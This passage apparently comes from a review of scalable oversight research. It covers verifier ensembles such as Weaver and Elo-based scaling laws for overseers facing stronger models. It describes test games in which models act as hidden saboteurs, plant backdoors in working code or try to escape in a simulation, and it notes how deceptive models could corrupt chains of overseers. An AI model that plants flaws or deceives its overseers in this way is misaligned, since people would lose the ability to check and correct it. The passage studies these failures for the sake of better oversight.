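A group of weak verifiers may catch errors that a single one would miss. Suppose each of three verifiers accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and half of all answers are correct. An answer that one verifier accepts is correct 73% of the time. If the verifiers' mistakes are independent, all three accept 51.2% of correct answers and only 2.7% of wrong ones, so an answer that all three accept is correct 95% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, an answer that all three accept is still correct only 73% of the time.

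Saad-Falcon and colleagues built a system called Weaver that gives more weight to better verifiers. It needs correct labels for only about 1% of the questions. For the rest, it estimates the verifiers' accuracy from how often they agree. If a share $\pi$ of the answers is correct, and verifiers $i$ and $j$ make independent mistakes, then they both accept an answer with probability

$$\pi\,\text{TPR}_i\,\text{TPR}_j + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}_i\,\text{FPR}_j.$$

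Weaver fits the verifiers' true and false positive rates to the observed agreement between every pair of them. It then uses these rates to estimate the probability that each answer is correct.

In the main test, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 100 answers to each question. The table shows average accuracy over four sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| How the answer was chosen | Correct |
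|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Unweighted average of ten verifiers | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver, with 33 verifiers | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

Weighting therefore made a large difference. But some of the 33 verifiers were as large as the generator, so the result doesn't show that a group of much weaker models could check a stronger one. Weaver also chose only among finished answers, and the generator never trained against it.

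The method's weakness is that it assumes the verifiers make independent mistakes. If several verifiers all score long answers too highly, they will often agree, and Weaver can treat their agreement as a sign of accuracy and give them more weight. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional verifier helped less than the one before, which they attribute partly to biases that the verifiers share on hard questions. Weaver also had trouble with a set of very difficult competition problems, where few of the answers were correct. Weak verifiers most need help on problems like these, and repeated checks can't catch a mistake that all the verifiers make.

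### How success falls as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how well overseers of different strengths did against models trying to get past them. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in eleven. Each model had a rating for general ability, based on people's preferences between chatbot answers, and separate ratings for playing each side of four games. They then fitted lines relating general ability to skill at each game.

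The table gives their estimates of how often oversight would succeed when the model under oversight is 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden saboteur in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

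Debate looks far better than the other games, but a judge who tossed a coin would succeed 50% of the time. As the gap grows further, estimated success falls towards 50% in debate and generally falls in the other games too.

As models became more capable, they improved more at planting flaws in code than at finding them. The stronger models' advantage at planting flaws came from writing programs that still worked with the flaw inside. Once a flawed program worked, a stronger model's version was no more likely to escape detection. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models' mistakes in mathematics were harder to catch. The flaws here, however, were deliberate and fairly simple.

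The estimates in the table allow for a chain of overseers. A trusted model oversees one slightly stronger than itself, and if that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the next overseer. In the simplest case, each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill on both sides. Let $D$ be the total gap in ability, $n$ the number of steps and $a$ the overseer's advantage in the game over an equally capable opponent. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is

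$$\left(1 + 10^{(D/n\,-\,a)/400}\right)^{-n}.$$

More steps make each one easier but add another chance to fail. With a gap of 400 points, the formula gives the following results.

| Overseer's advantage, $a$ | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| None | 9.1% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| −200 points | 3.1% | 0.8% | 0.05% |

A chain helps only if the game already favours the overseer, and it can help much more when the gap is larger. With a gap of 1,000 points and an overseer advantage of 600, success rises from 9% with one step to 62% with six.

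Engels and colleagues extrapolated from single games rather than running such a chain. They had instructed models to be deceptive in those games, and they assumed that the steps of the chain were independent. In practice, a single failure could spoil every later step, because a deceptive model that an overseer wrongly approves becomes the next overseer.

### Strength, structure or a chain

A verifier does not have to be as strong as the generator overall, but without outside help it still has to recognise the particular errors that the generator makes. Proof checkers are the clearest example of a weaker verifier that works. Kirchner and colleagues also got better results with a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size than with one of equal size. Gemini 3 Flash solved only an eighth of the puzzles, but it still judged Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers much better with a critic's help. The sharp drop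 in error detection that Zhou and colleagues measured supports the opposite view, that a verifier must be at least as strong as the generator. Jain's weaker outside verifier made selection slightly worse, which adds only a little support.

Another view is that the right structure can replace strength, so that a well-designed exchange keeps a judge accurate even as the generator pulls further ahead. Interactive proofs show that this is possible for claims with an exact definition, but the evidence is much weaker for ordinary questions. Jiang and colleagues' judges did no better than chance with debate, and two of Elasky and colleagues' five judges gained nothing. The judges that did gain relied on a strong critic, so the structure gave them access to another model's strength. It would replace strength only if a weak judge could still reach the right verdict when the critic was trying to deceive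 it.

A chain of verifiers, each slightly weaker than the model it checks, is meant to work where a single, much weaker verifier would fail. Calculations by Engels and colleagues support this only for tasks that favour the overseer. For Backdoor Code, they estimate that two steps are best at moderate capability gaps but one step is best at large gaps, because stronger models improve more as saboteurs than as overseers. Smaller steps could also make errors harder to detect. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers accept more wrong answers from models similar to themselves, and neighbouring models in a chain may be similar, especially if each one helps to train the next.
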